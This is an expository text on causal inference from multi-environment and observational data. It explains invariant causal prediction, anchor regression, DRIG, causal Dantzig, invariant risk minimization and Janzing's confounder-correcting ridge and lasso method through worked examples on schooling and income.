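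Intervening on a single parent of Y is sometimes enough to reveal all of Y's parents. Barring coincidences among the coefficients, it is enough if every other parent directly affects the one intervened on, which affects none of them, even indirectly.

These conditions are hard to check in advance because they concern the causal system the analyst is trying to discover. The procedure's guarantee holds without them, but when they fail, the procedure returns fewer causes or none.

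### Environments that change Y directly

A country that fixes public salaries by diploma violates the assumption. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reply that such a violation will usually lead to missed discoveries rather than false ones. Under faithfulness, no set is then invariant, so with enough data the tests reject every set and the procedure returns nothing. In the two-environment example, if the noise in income had variance 2 in environment 2, none of the four sets would be invariant.

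The reply depends on what the method returns when no set passes. Peters and colleagues return the empty set. Li and Goeman follow the rule that the intersection of no sets is everything, so they would name every predictor as a cause. Both conventions are safe when the assumption holds, but when it fails and no set passes, only the first avoids the risk of naming false causes. The reply also assumes a large sample. In a small one, the tests might reject S* and accept a wrong set.

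When changes to Y are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set if it is invariant after leaving out a small number of environments. The analyst doesn't need to know which environments changed Y.

A different kind of stability may also remain. Du and Xiang, in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, consider Y = aX1 + X2 + noise, where a differs between environments, and a child of Y given by X3 = Y + X1 + noise. The coefficient a affects X3 as well, so an analyst can learn about it without seeing Y. Let M be the best prediction of X3 from X1 and X2 within an environment. When all the variables are normal with variance-1 noise, the best prediction of Y there is

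½M − X1 + ½X3,

and these coefficients do not depend on a. In a new environment, the analyst fits M from the predictors alone and applies the formula. This gives a forecast of Y even though its mechanism has changed, but it doesn't identify causes, and it only works if Y has a child among the predictors.

### Hidden confounders

Hidden confounders also violate the assumption. In the earlier schooling example, the slope was 4 in the first country and 3 in the one with the scholarship scheme, so the set {education} fails. The empty set also fails, so the procedure returns nothing.

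In larger systems, the procedure may still return some variables. Peters and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, every variable it returns in large samples is an ancestor of Y, meaning a direct or indirect cause. They show that if an accepted set contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, at least one of them can be removed and the set will still be accepted. Repeating this leaves an accepted set containing only ancestors. The procedure returns the intersection of all accepted sets, which must lie inside this one. In one of their examples, it returns an indirect cause but omits the direct one, whose relation to Y is confounded.

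They also describe a version that allows for confounding. It requires that the environments affect neither the hidden cause nor the equation for Y. The analyst then looks for coefficients b that give Y − bX the same distribution in every environment, without requiring Y − bX to be independent of X.

This works in the first two countries. For a slope b, the variance of income − b × education is higher in the second country by 2(2 − b)², because the scholarship scheme adds 2 to the variance of education and leaves its covariance with status unchanged. The difference is zero only at the causal coefficient, b = 2. Peters and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough for any number of predictors if the second adds independent variation in every direction.

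The difficulty is computing the right b. Regression no longer finds it, because regression always makes the residuals uncorrelated with X. Without further assumptions about the interventions, the analyst has to try a grid of values for b, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

### Low power

In practice, the procedure often returns few causes or none. One reason is that the environments differ too little, but taking the intersection can also discard information. In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) give an example in which X1 and X3 are the direct causes of Y, and X2 causes X3. The environments change X1 and X2 but not the equation that links X2 to X3, so X2 can stand in for X3. Six sets pass, including {X1, X2} and {X1, X3}, but only X1 is in all six, so the procedure omits X3.

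Yet all six contain X2 or X3, so at least one of those two must be a cause. Li and Goeman turn this reasoning into a general method. For any group of predictors, they count how many belong to each accepted set and take the smallest count. With probability at least 1 − q, S* is among the accepted sets, and the smallest count is then a lower bound on the number of causes in the group. These bounds hold for all groups at once, so an analyst may look at the data before choosing a group. They also keep every discovery of the original procedure and need no extra assumptions.

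In one simulated dataset, eight of the ten predictors are causes. At a fairly lenient q of 20%, the original procedure returns only X4. The bounds also imply that at least three of X1, X4, X6 and X9 are causes, and in fact exactly three are.

They also offer a weaker guarantee that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the claims made. In the same dataset, it permits larger sets, including one of seven predictors, two of which are not causes. The share of non-causes in that set is 29%, above the nominal 20%, but the limit applies to the average over many datasets. A biologist choosing genes for follow-up experiments might accept this weaker guarantee, while someone setting policy on a single variable probably would not.

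A weak test also reduces power. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The faster of the two original tests fits a single slope of 0.5 to both. The residuals then have variance 2.25 in each environment, so the test accepts {X2}. It also accepts the true set {X1}, so the intersection is empty. The Chow test would detect the difference in slopes. Zhang and colleagues' own method compares the slopes and residual variances of separate regressions, and in their experiments it finds more causes than the original procedure.

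### The number of sets

Thirteen predictors have 8,192 subsets, and forty have about a trillion. Peters and colleagues give some shortcuts. The search can stop as soon as the empty set passes or the accepted sets have no predictor in common. When there are causes to find, though, it has to test every set. The analyst can limit the size of the sets or first discard predictors with a lasso, choosing its penalty by ordinary cross-validation. If this screening keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − q, the overall guarantee weakens to 1 − 2q.

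Gu and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm works in every case, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) They consider two environments with exactly known variances and covariances, and ask only whether some non-empty set has the same non-zero coefficients in both. This problem is NP-hard, even when the data identify the answer. By contrast, finding the best linear predictor in either environment takes only simple arithmetic. Estimation is also hard, so no fast algorithm can guarantee even reasonably accurate coefficients in general. This is one reason to use penalised methods, which do not require exact invariance.

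A worst-case result does not rule out algorithms that do well on typical problems. Zhang and colleagues score each set of predictors by how much its coefficients and residual variances differ between environments. To test a predictor, they find the lowest score among the sets without it. If even that score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant set must contain the predictor. In the two-environment example, with equal weight on coefficients and variances, the lowest-scoring set without X1 is {X2}, with a score of 0.054, and the lowest-scoring set without X2 is {X1}, with a score of 0. Given enough data, the method therefore selects X1 but not X2.

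The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables are 0 or 1 and indicate whether each predictor is included. Allowing values between 0 and 1 makes the problem easier, and its optimal value is a lower bound on the score. The solver can discard a whole family of predictor sets if the family's bound is worse than the best score found so far. If it stops early, it can report how far that score might be from the optimum. Running time still rises steeply with the number of predictors, and the error guarantee holds only in large samples.

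### Bayesian versions

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace acceptance and rejection with a probability for each set. They fit the distribution of Y given the set on the pooled data and separately in each environment. The posterior probability of the set is proportional to its prior probability times the product, over all records, of the pooled density divided by the local one. If the set is invariant, the two densities agree and the product stays near 1. Otherwise the product shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and it shrinks faster the more the environments differ.

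In the two-environment example with 1,000 records from each, the set with the next-largest product after {X1} is {X1, X2}, at about e⁻⁵⁵. The posterior therefore concentrates on {X1}, which the original procedure also returns. The two approaches differ when several sets are invariant. If the variance of X1 never changes, the empty set and {X1} both have products near 1, and the posterior divides between them largely according to the prior. The original procedure returns the empty set in that case. The data contribute little to the choice between the two sets, even though the Bayesian answer may look more informative.

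The exact calculation still covers all 2^p sets. Wu and colleagues provide an approximation that estimates one inclusion probability per predictor, and they ran it with 6,169 predictors. Unlike the mixed-integer solver, the approximation cannot show how close its answer is to the best one.

The original tests and this posterior both assess whether predictions are stable, but a stable prediction can use an effect of Y, as it did with X2 when only the variance of X1 changed. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) tries to exclude such effects by modelling them explicitly. In its model, each predictor either enters the equation for Y with one coefficient shared by all environments, or has its own equation in which it depends on Y, with a separate coefficient for each environment. The posterior gives a probability for each role. The paper's proof that the data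 identify the right roles assumes, among other things, that the link from Y to its effects differs between environments, so it would not apply if house values depended on income in exactly the same way everywhere.

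## Trading fit against stability, and tuning the trade by cross-validation

In the example with schooling, income and house value, only schooling was an invariant predictor, but house value predicted income better except where higher earners live in cheaper houses. Someone who expects moderate changes might prefer a compromise between the invariant predictor and the one that fits best. Several methods find one by adding a penalty for instability to the usual error, which also avoids searching through 2^p sets.

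These methods can be used for stable prediction, which means a low error in the worst plausible environment, or for causal estimation, which means finding β. The two aims coincide if interventions can change the predictors in any way, since the causal coefficients then have the smallest worst-case error. If the interventions are bounded, another predictor may do better, as *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) notes. The paper also shows that predicting beyond the observed range of X takes strong assumptions about the shape of the function, for example that it continues in a straight line, as the linear methods already assume.

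### Anchor regression

An anchor is a variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as a label for the environment. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, split the residual r = Y − bX into its average in each environment and the deviation from that average. They then choose b to minimize

E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ E[(E[r | A])²],

where A is the anchor. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. With γ = 0 the method ignores differences between the environments' averages. A very large γ forces the average residual towards zero in every environment, and the result is the econometricians' instrumental-variable estimate. That estimate equals β if the anchor affects Y only through X, shares no hidden cause with Y, and moves the predictors in enough different ways.

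One of their examples has a hidden cause H and an anchor that is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1, and the causal coefficient is 1. The penalised error is (3 − b)² + (1 + γ)(1 − b)² + 1, which is smallest at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). In a new environment that shifts X by a fixed amount t, the error is (3 − b)² + (1 + t²)(1 − b)² + 1. This is the same expression with t² in place of γ, so choosing γ amounts to choosing the largest shift to prepare for.

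| γ | Slope b | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| infinite (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal slope is the best of the four only for shifts larger than about 3.5.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version for linear systems. For any b, the penalised error equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts that lie in the directions in which the anchors move the system and whose size is within a bound that grows with √γ. This guarantee on the predictions still holds when the anchors act directly on Y or on the hidden causes, but the b that minimises the penalised error then need not approach β as γ grows. β is also not always a good predictor in that case. In one of their examples, the shift acts on the hidden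 cause, and the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression whatever the size of the shift.

Comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 and infinite γ also provides a check for hidden confounding. If they are the same, every γ in between gives those coefficients too. They are then causal, and no hidden confounder links X and Y, provided that some anchor acts on each predictor and there are no exact cancellations. Most datasets with confounding will fail this check, so it is more useful for screening many candidate effects than for estimating a particular one.

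### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. In the schooling example, the scholarship scheme raises the variance of education from 2 to 4 but doesn't change its average, so anchor regression with country as the anchor returns the pooled slope of 3.33 for every γ.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, compare the errors themselves. Their method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), minimizes

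R₀(b) + γ × average of [Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)],

where Rₑ(b) is the mean squared error in environment e and R₀(b) is the lowest of these errors. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary regression in the calmest environment, and γ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data. For the two countries, the error in the second exceeds that in the first by 2(2 − b)², so the solution is b = (8 + 2γ)/(2 + γ). The slope falls from 4 at γ = 0 to 3.33 at γ = 1 and 2.57 at γ = 5, and approaches the causal coefficient, 2, as γ grows.

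DRIG's guarantee assumes linear equations with the same coefficients in every environment. It also assumes a reference environment in which the noise varies least in every direction, though an appendix relaxes this condition. The solution then minimizes the worst-case error over all environments whose noise exceeds the reference level by at most γ times the average excess in the training data. In the example, this covers countries where the other influences on schooling have variance up to 1 + γ. When environments differ only by shifts in averages, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

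If the noise in Y or the hidden causes also change between environments, the slope that best protects predictions against larger changes can differ from the causal effect. Suppose parents' status also varies more in the second country, with variance 1.5 instead of 1. The slope then tends to 2.8 as γ grows. This is the right slope for guarding against larger changes of the same kind, but an extra year of schooling still adds only 2 to income. Shen and colleagues derive a formula for this bias, which is zero if the environments change the predictors enough and don't directly change Y or the hidden causes.

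### Causal Dantzig

With two environments, DRIG for very large γ becomes an older estimator that aims directly at β. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, start from a condition they call inner-product invariance: for each predictor Xₖ, the mean of

Xₖ × (Y − βX)

is the same in every environment. Ordinary regression makes this mean zero, which gives the wrong slope under confounding. Causal Dantzig only requires it to be constant. In the schooling example, the remainder is 4 × status + luck, and its product with education averages 4 in both countries. Education has variance 2 and covariance 8 with income in the first country, and 4 and 12 in the second, so

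8 − 2β = 12 − 4β,

and β = 2. For many predictors, let Gₑ be the matrix of mean products among the predictors in environment e, and Zₑ the vector of their mean products with Y. Then β = (G₁ − G₂)⁻¹(Z₁ − Z₂). This single calculation replaces both the search over sets and the grid of candidate slopes that invariant causal prediction needs under confounding.

In return, the method restricts how environments may differ. The equations must be linear and keep their coefficients, and each environment may only add a contribution to the predictors that is uncorrelated with the existing noise. The scholarship scheme meets these conditions, but the lottery violates them by removing the influence of parents. If education has variance 1 under the lottery, its covariance with income is 2, and comparing the first country with the third gives 8 − 2β = 2 − β, or β = 6. This estimate is further from the truth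 than the ordinary slope of 4. Invariant causal prediction, however, would permit such a change if status were measured.

Suppose one environment has no interventions, and the interventions in the others vary independently of each other. Then the data identify β if and only if each predictor receives an intervention in at least one environment. Two environments can be enough, whereas an instrumental-variable analysis would need at least as many instruments as predictors. The condition still holds when the predictors are measured with error, as long as the error has the same distribution in every environment. If some predictors never receive an intervention, many coefficient vectors solve the equations. Each solution still has the same residual distribution in any new environment that perturbs only the predictors already perturbed, so stable prediction is possible even though β is not identified.

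### Causal regularization with two environments

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop most of these assumptions. They take two environments with finite second moments and restrict only the predictor to be linear. Neither environment has to be free of interventions, and the data need not come from a causal system at all. (The method is unrelated to Janzing's penalties for a single distribution, despite the similar name.)

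They begin with two quantities:

- the pooled risk, R₊(b) = R₁(b) + R₂(b)
- the risk difference, R_Δ(b) = R₁(b) − R₂(b)

Pooled regression minimizes the first. The second has zero gradient in b where G_Δ b = Z_Δ, with G_Δ = G₁ − G₂ and Z_Δ = Z₁ − Z₂. This is the causal Dantzig equation. If G_Δ is invertible, it has one solution, b*.

The risk difference can't serve as a penalty directly, because it may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so that it has no minimum. The eigenvalues of G_Δ measure these curvatures. Berarducci and colleagues replace each eigenvalue by its absolute value, call the resulting matrix G_Δ⁺, and define the convex risk difference as

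R_Δ⁺(b) = (b − b*)ᵀ G_Δ⁺ (b − b*).

This is never negative, and it is zero at b*. The estimator minimizes ½R₊(b) + ½γR_Δ⁺(b), and its closed form is

b_γ = (G₊ + γG_Δ⁺)⁻¹ (Z₊ + γG_Δ⁺b*),

where G₊ and Z₊ are sums over the two environments. At γ = 0 this is pooled regression, and for large γ it approaches b*.

In the first two environments of the house-value example, b* is 1 for schooling and 0 for house value. The estimator gives house value the coefficient 8/(11 + γ) and schooling the rest of 1:

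| γ | Schooling | House value | Average error in the two environments | Convex risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.001 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The convergence is slow because the noise in house values differs so little between the environments, with variances of 0.25 and 0.5.

Let Mₑ be the matrix of all second moments of X and Y in environment e, let M₊ be the sum of Mₑ over the two environments, and let M_Δ⁺ extend G_Δ⁺ to include Y. As with anchor regression, the penalised error is a worst case. It equals the largest error over all distributions whose second-moment matrix is at most ½M₊ + ½γM_Δ⁺ in every direction. A normal distribution with this matrix attains the maximum.

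The proof needs no causal model, because the bound defines the class of environments. The guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that this class includes the environments of interest. In the example, the class excludes the environment where higher earners live in cheaper houses, whatever the value of γ. The predictor with γ = 10 has a lower error there than pooled regression, 2.52 against 5.23, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

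For a causal reading of the limit, Berarducci and colleagues state three conditions:

1. The mean of Y given its causal parents is linear and the same in every environment.
2. Inner-product invariance holds for all the predictors, including those that are not causes.
3. G_Δ is invertible, so the environments differ in every direction.

Under these conditions b* is unique and equals the causal coefficients β, so the path leads from pooled regression to β. The proof uses only conditions 2 and 3. In the schooling example, the slope differs between countries, so condition 1 fails, but the limit is still the causal coefficient.

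Condition 2 is necessary. The first house-value environment and the one where higher earners live in cheaper houses have the same equation for income, so condition 1 holds. But the product of house value and the noise in income averages 1 in the first and −1 in the other. If a is the coefficient on schooling and c the one on house value, the risk difference is 4c(a − 2), which has a saddle point at a = 2, c = 0. Pooled regression gives the causal coefficients, a = 1 and c = 0, because the two opposite housing relations cancel. Raising γ then pulls the schooling coefficient from 1 towards 2. At a = 2, c = 0, the error is 2 in both environments, which is no better than guessing the average income for everyone.

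A direct change to Y can also make the stable coefficients differ from the causal ones. In one of the paper's examples, the second environment shifts Y, and the coefficients tend to about 0.44 and −0.92, although the causal ones are 1 and 0.

### Invariant risk minimization

All these penalties operate on measured variables such as schooling. An image is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the variables as well. Its method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the input such that the same predictor w, applied to Φ, is optimal in every environment. Among the pairs (Φ, w) that meet this condition, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total error.

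That is hard to compute, because each environment requires its own optimization inside the main one. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and minimizes

Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ × [slope of Rₑ(wΦ) in w, at w = 1]² }.

The slope is zero if no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error in that environment. Unlike the tests of invariant causal prediction, this condition allows the noise in Y to vary. Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that minimizing the largest training error is no substitute, because under regularity conditions the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors, and using spurious predictors can still lower such an average.

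With few environments, though, the IRM condition is weak. In the first two house-value environments, the combination 0.077 × schooling + 0.857 × house value satisfies it exactly, because regressing income on this combination gives a slope of 1 in both. The combination's total error is 0.61, compared with 2 for schooling alone, so IRM selects the combination. But where higher earners live in cheaper houses, the combination's error is 6.8.

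Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that such failures are common. They analysed a classification problem with some invariant features and some whose link to the label varies by environment. If the representation is linear and there are no more environments than varying features, a predictor that relies on the varying features can satisfy the constraint and have lower error than the best invariant predictor. For nonlinear representations, they constructed predictors that make the practical penalty nearly zero but behave like predictors trained on pooled data in new environments that don't closely resemble the training ones.

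Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that even with unlimited data, the practical version of IRM can miss an invariance that the original formulation would capture. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) then added a constraint on how much information the representation keeps, and proved that this helps in some linear classification problems where IRM alone fails. IRM still matters mainly because it brought the question into deep learning. Shen and colleagues remark that most methods in this family offer no guarantee for shifts of limited size, which are the shifts that usually matter in applications.

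### Choosing the penalty

We can't use ordinary cross-validation to choose γ for either aim, because it estimates the average error in the training environments. In the house-value table, that error is lowest at γ = 0.

For stable prediction, γ should reflect how large a change the analyst expects, which can't be learned from the training data. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the new environment, the user must set γ by domain expertise. Sometimes a little such data is available. A new hospital, for instance, may have admission records for many intensive-care patients but heart rates after 48 hours for only a few, and Shen and colleagues use both to calibrate the penalty. For anchor regression, if the new environments resemble draws from the old ones, the analyst can instead choose γ to minimize a high percentile of the error across values of the anchor. With normally distributed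 data, γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile.

By contrast, we can test candidate causal coefficients against the data. The regularized version of causal Dantzig picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy the invariance equations up to a tolerance λ. To choose λ, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen split the records within each environment into folds, fit on all folds but one, and recompute G₁ − G₂ and Z₁ − Z₂ on the held-out fold. The score is the largest violation of the equations on that fold. They never pool records from different environments, and the score does not include prediction error.

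Berarducci and colleagues choose γ in much the same way. They follow the usual steps of cross-validation, but score each b_γ on the held-out fold by the convex risk difference instead of the prediction error.

This score requires two environments. If an analyst splits a single dataset at random and treats the halves as environments, G_Δ and Z_Δ shrink to zero as the sample grows. The risk difference therefore also shrinks to zero for every b, and any difference in a finite sample is sampling noise.

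If both distributions are known exactly, the convex risk difference falls steadily as γ rises, as in the last column of the table, so cross-validation would always choose the largest γ available. It did so in both of the paper's illustrations where the limit is causal. It can choose an intermediate γ when the environments are similar, because b* is then hard to estimate and a large γ makes the coefficients erratic. The selected γ therefore reflects how well the data determine b*, and is a poor guide to how much fit is worth giving up for stability. If inner-product invariance fails, the procedure will push the estimate just as strongly towards the wrong coefficients, such as 2 for schooling in the saddle example.

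### Cross-validation over many experiments

Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, do score predictions of Y, but arrange the folds so that confounding can't improve the score. They consider an internet company that has run hundreds of randomised experiments, each slightly changing several things. A video site, for example, may want to know how watching funny or serious videos affects subscriptions. Each experimental group serves as an instrument, and the standard estimate regresses the groups' average Y on their average X.

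This estimate is biased when each group has a finite number of people, even if there are infinitely many groups, because a group's average still contains the average of its members' hidden traits. Suppose each schooling experiment uses groups of 100 people, and the equations for education and income are the same as before. If the experiments' effects on average education have variance 0.02, the estimate converges to 3 instead of 2. If that variance is 1, it converges to 2.04. Peysakhovich and Eckles therefore set a group's average X to zero unless it differs from its usual value by more than chance would explain, so that only the stronger experiments count. A stricter threshold reduces bias but increases variance, because fewer experiments remain.

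To choose the threshold, they split every group into two halves, estimate β on the first halves, and use the average X of each first half to predict the average Y of the matching second half. The two halves received the same treatment but contain different people, so they share the effect of the experiment but not the chance average of hidden traits. Predicting the second half's Y from its own X would bring confounding back, because both averages would come from the same people. In their simulations, this naive score was best with almost no thresholding, while the split score closely followed the true causal error.

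The split score is also biased toward slopes that are too small, because the first half's average X is a noisy measure of the experiment's effect on X. With halves of 50 people and effects of variance 1, the best-scoring fixed slope in the schooling example would be 1.92. The method also needs every experiment to affect Y only through the measured X. An experiment that makes the site load faster might raise subscriptions without changing what people watch, and this effect would carry over to the second half just as an effect through X does.

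## One distribution: correcting for hidden causes as if they were overfitting

All the methods so far choose a penalty by comparing environments or experiments. With only one observational distribution, there is nothing to compare, and with enough data ordinary cross-validation selects almost no penalty. Janzing nevertheless proposes using ridge regression and the lasso to correct for confounding. He argues that least squares goes wrong in much the same way under confounding as under overfitting, so penalties that reduce overfitting may also help with confounding.

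### The same error from two sources

Let Y = βX + E, where X now stands for many predictors and E for everything else that affects Y. Least squares returns

β + (covariance matrix of X)⁻¹ × (covariances of X with E).

As with one predictor, the second term is an error. In a small unconfounded sample it is due to chance, and in a confounded population it equals the confounding part Γ. Ridge and lasso shrink the coefficients in both cases.

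That is not yet a reason to use them. If a hidden cause makes the regression coefficient smaller than β, shrinking it further makes matters worse. Janzing therefore needs a model of how confounding errors are distributed, and he builds one in which they behave exactly like sampling errors:

1. There are ℓ independent hidden sources, each with variance 1.
2. Each of the d predictors is a weighted sum of the sources. The weights form the "mixing matrix" M, with one row per source.
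3. E is another weighted sum of the same sources, with random weights α.
4. Y = βX + E, where β comes from a distribution of its own.

His theorem compares this population with a finite, unconfounded sample of n people. Suppose that ℓ = n, that M has the same distribution as the sample's table of predictors, and that α has the same distribution as the sample's noise. Then β, the covariance matrix of X, and the covariances of X with E and with Y have the same joint distribution in both cases.

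The proof compares the covariances in the two cases. If X̂ is the suitably scaled table of predictors, with one row per person, and Ê is the column of noise, the sample covariances are X̂ᵀX̂ and X̂ᵀÊ. In the confounded population they are MᵀM and Mᵀα. Replacing X̂ by M and Ê by α turns the first case into the second, so each hidden source corresponds to a survey respondent. The sources that push a predictor up may happen to push Y up too, just as the people with high values of a predictor in a small sample may happen to have high noise.

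This model contains confounding even though every random quantity in it has mean zero, which led a reviewer of Janzing's NeurIPS 2019 paper to ask whether it had any. Γ averages to zero over many imaginary populations, but each population has one fixed set of weights, for which Γ is generally not zero.

The zero average matters, though, as it did when scoring across distributions. It does not suit a hidden cause such as parents' status, which usually raises both schooling and income. Janzing says he chose the simplest non-trivial scenario over the most realistic one. In the preprint, he asks readers not to quote the claim that standard penalties reduce confounding without also mentioning its strong assumptions.

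### The penalty that follows

Ridge regression has a well-known Bayesian justification for finite samples, and Janzing carries it over to an infinite one. Suppose the coefficients in β are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance σ_β², and the weights in α likewise with variance σ_α². Given the whole observational distribution, the logarithm of the posterior probability of a candidate β is, up to a constant,

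−‖β‖² / (2σ_β²) − Var(Y − βX) / (2σ_α²),

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Maximizing this is the same as minimizing

Var(Y − βX) + λ‖β‖², with λ = σ_α² / σ_β².

This is ridge regression applied to a distribution instead of a sample. If the prior for β falls off with the sum of the absolute coefficients, the same steps lead to the lasso. The derivation requires an assumption only about the part of E that a linear combination of the predictors can reproduce, because the rest of E contributes the same amount for every β.

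With one predictor of variance 1, the observed slope is β + Γ. If β and Γ come from normal distributions with the same variance, the best guess at β is half the slope, which is the ridge estimate with λ = 1. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so the penalty stays at 1 however large the survey becomes. But the analyst needs to know the ratio σ_α² / σ_β², which cross-validation, AIC and BIC can't provide.

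### How confounding tilts the coefficients

Janzing takes the ratio from a line of work that began with a single hidden cause. In *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) assume that the process that generates X and the process by which X affects Y carry no information about each other. This is the independent mechanisms assumption. In its most general form, it means that knowing one process does not shorten the description of the other. Nobody can compute these description lengths, so Janzing and Schölkopf use a geometric version, in which β has no special orientation relative to the covariance matrix of X.

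In an invented example, twenty predictors form ten pairs, such as scores on ten pairs of similar tests. Every predictor has variance 1, the two in a pair have correlation 0.8, and different pairs are uncorrelated. The two scores in a pair mostly move together, so their sum, scaled by 1/√2, has variance 1.8, while their difference, scaled the same way, has variance 0.2. These scaled sums and differences are the principal components of X, and their variances are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix.

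A regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance. When X causes Y, the covariance along a direction is proportional to the variance of X in that direction, so the division recovers β. In Janzing's random model, the covariance of X with E typically grows only with the square root of that variance. Dividing by a variance of v leaves a confounding part with variance σ_α²/v, which is largest in the directions where X varies least. Janzing and Schölkopf (2018) derived this for many hidden sources at once in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*.

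With σ_β² = σ_α² = 1, the expected squared coefficients in the example are:

| Direction | Variance of X | Causal part | Confounding part | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a pair | 1.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Difference of a pair | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The differences account for about 79% of the squared length of the regression vector. They would account for about half if there were no confounding, and 90% if there were only confounding. An analyst can measure this share from X and Y alone and use it to infer the ratio θ = σ_α²/σ_β².

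For one pair, the share in a single population could be almost anything. Over hundreds of directions the random variation averages out, which is why the method needs many predictors. In general, let vᵢ be the eigenvalues and wᵢ the share of the regression vector's squared length along direction i. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that minimizes

average of log(vᵢ + θ) + log Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ/(vᵢ + θ).

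The confounding strength,

ζ = ‖Γ‖² / (‖β‖² + ‖Γ‖²),

is then approximately τθ/(1 + τθ), where τ is the average of 1/vᵢ. In the example θ = 1 and τ = 2.78, so ζ is 0.74.

Overfitting produces the same tilt, because a finite sample contains the least information about β along directions in which X hardly varies. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that their method cannot distinguish overfitting from hidden causes. They also see this as an advantage, because the method can flag a regression vector that misrepresents the causal effect for either reason.

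### ConCorr

Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, uses the estimated confounding strength to set the penalty:

1. Rescale the predictors to variance 1, if desired.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of X and the covariances of X with Y.
3. Compute the ordinary regression coefficients β̃.
4. Estimate ζ from the tilt of β̃.
5. Estimate the squared length of the causal vector as (1 − ζ)‖β̃‖². This uses the fact that two independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so that ‖β̃‖² ≈ ‖β‖² + ‖Γ‖².
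6. Find the λ at which the ridge or lasso coefficients have this squared length.
7. Return those coefficients.

In step 6, the published paper mistakenly compares the squared length with the square root of the estimate, but the preprint gives the correct comparison. The estimate of ζ assumes normally distributed coefficients, which suits ridge better than the lasso. Janzing includes the lasso because sparse solutions are easier to interpret, and because strong confounding should still tilt the coefficients the same way.

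In the example with ten pairs, step 5 gives a squared length of about 26% of that of β̃, and ridge regression reaches this at λ = 0.32. The Bayesian derivation recommends λ = θ = 1 instead. The expected squared error of the coefficients, per pair, is:

| Penalty | Sum multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (ordinary regression) | 1 | 1 | 5.56 |
| λ = 0.32 (ConCorr) | 0.85 | 0.38 | 1.54 |
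| λ = 1 (Bayesian) | 0.64 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| λ infinite (ignore X) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

ConCorr achieves most of the possible improvement, but its penalty is too weak under its own model. The best estimate of an uncertain vector is shorter than the vector itself, so matching the true length leaves in too much confounding. Step 4 already estimates θ, so an analyst who trusts the model could use that estimate as the ridge penalty.

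In Janzing's simulations, ConCorr usually came closer to β than cross-validation did, and it also did so for some measured systems. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the zero means also complained that Janzing gives practitioners no way to check how much confounding remains after the correction. That complaint is valid, because ridge can only move the estimate along one path from β̃ to zero, and β is generally not on that path.

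### When the tilt misleads

The direction of the tilt depends on how the hidden causes act. In their 2017 paper, Janzing and Schölkopf give a case with the opposite tilt. Suppose one hidden cause affects all the predictors, which would otherwise be uncorrelated and have equal variances. X then varies most in the direction of that cause's effect, and the confounding part of the regression vector lies exactly along that direction. If X would vary very unequally in different directions even without the hidden cause, and the cause adds little variance, the confounding part leans towards the low-variance directions, as in the 2018 model.

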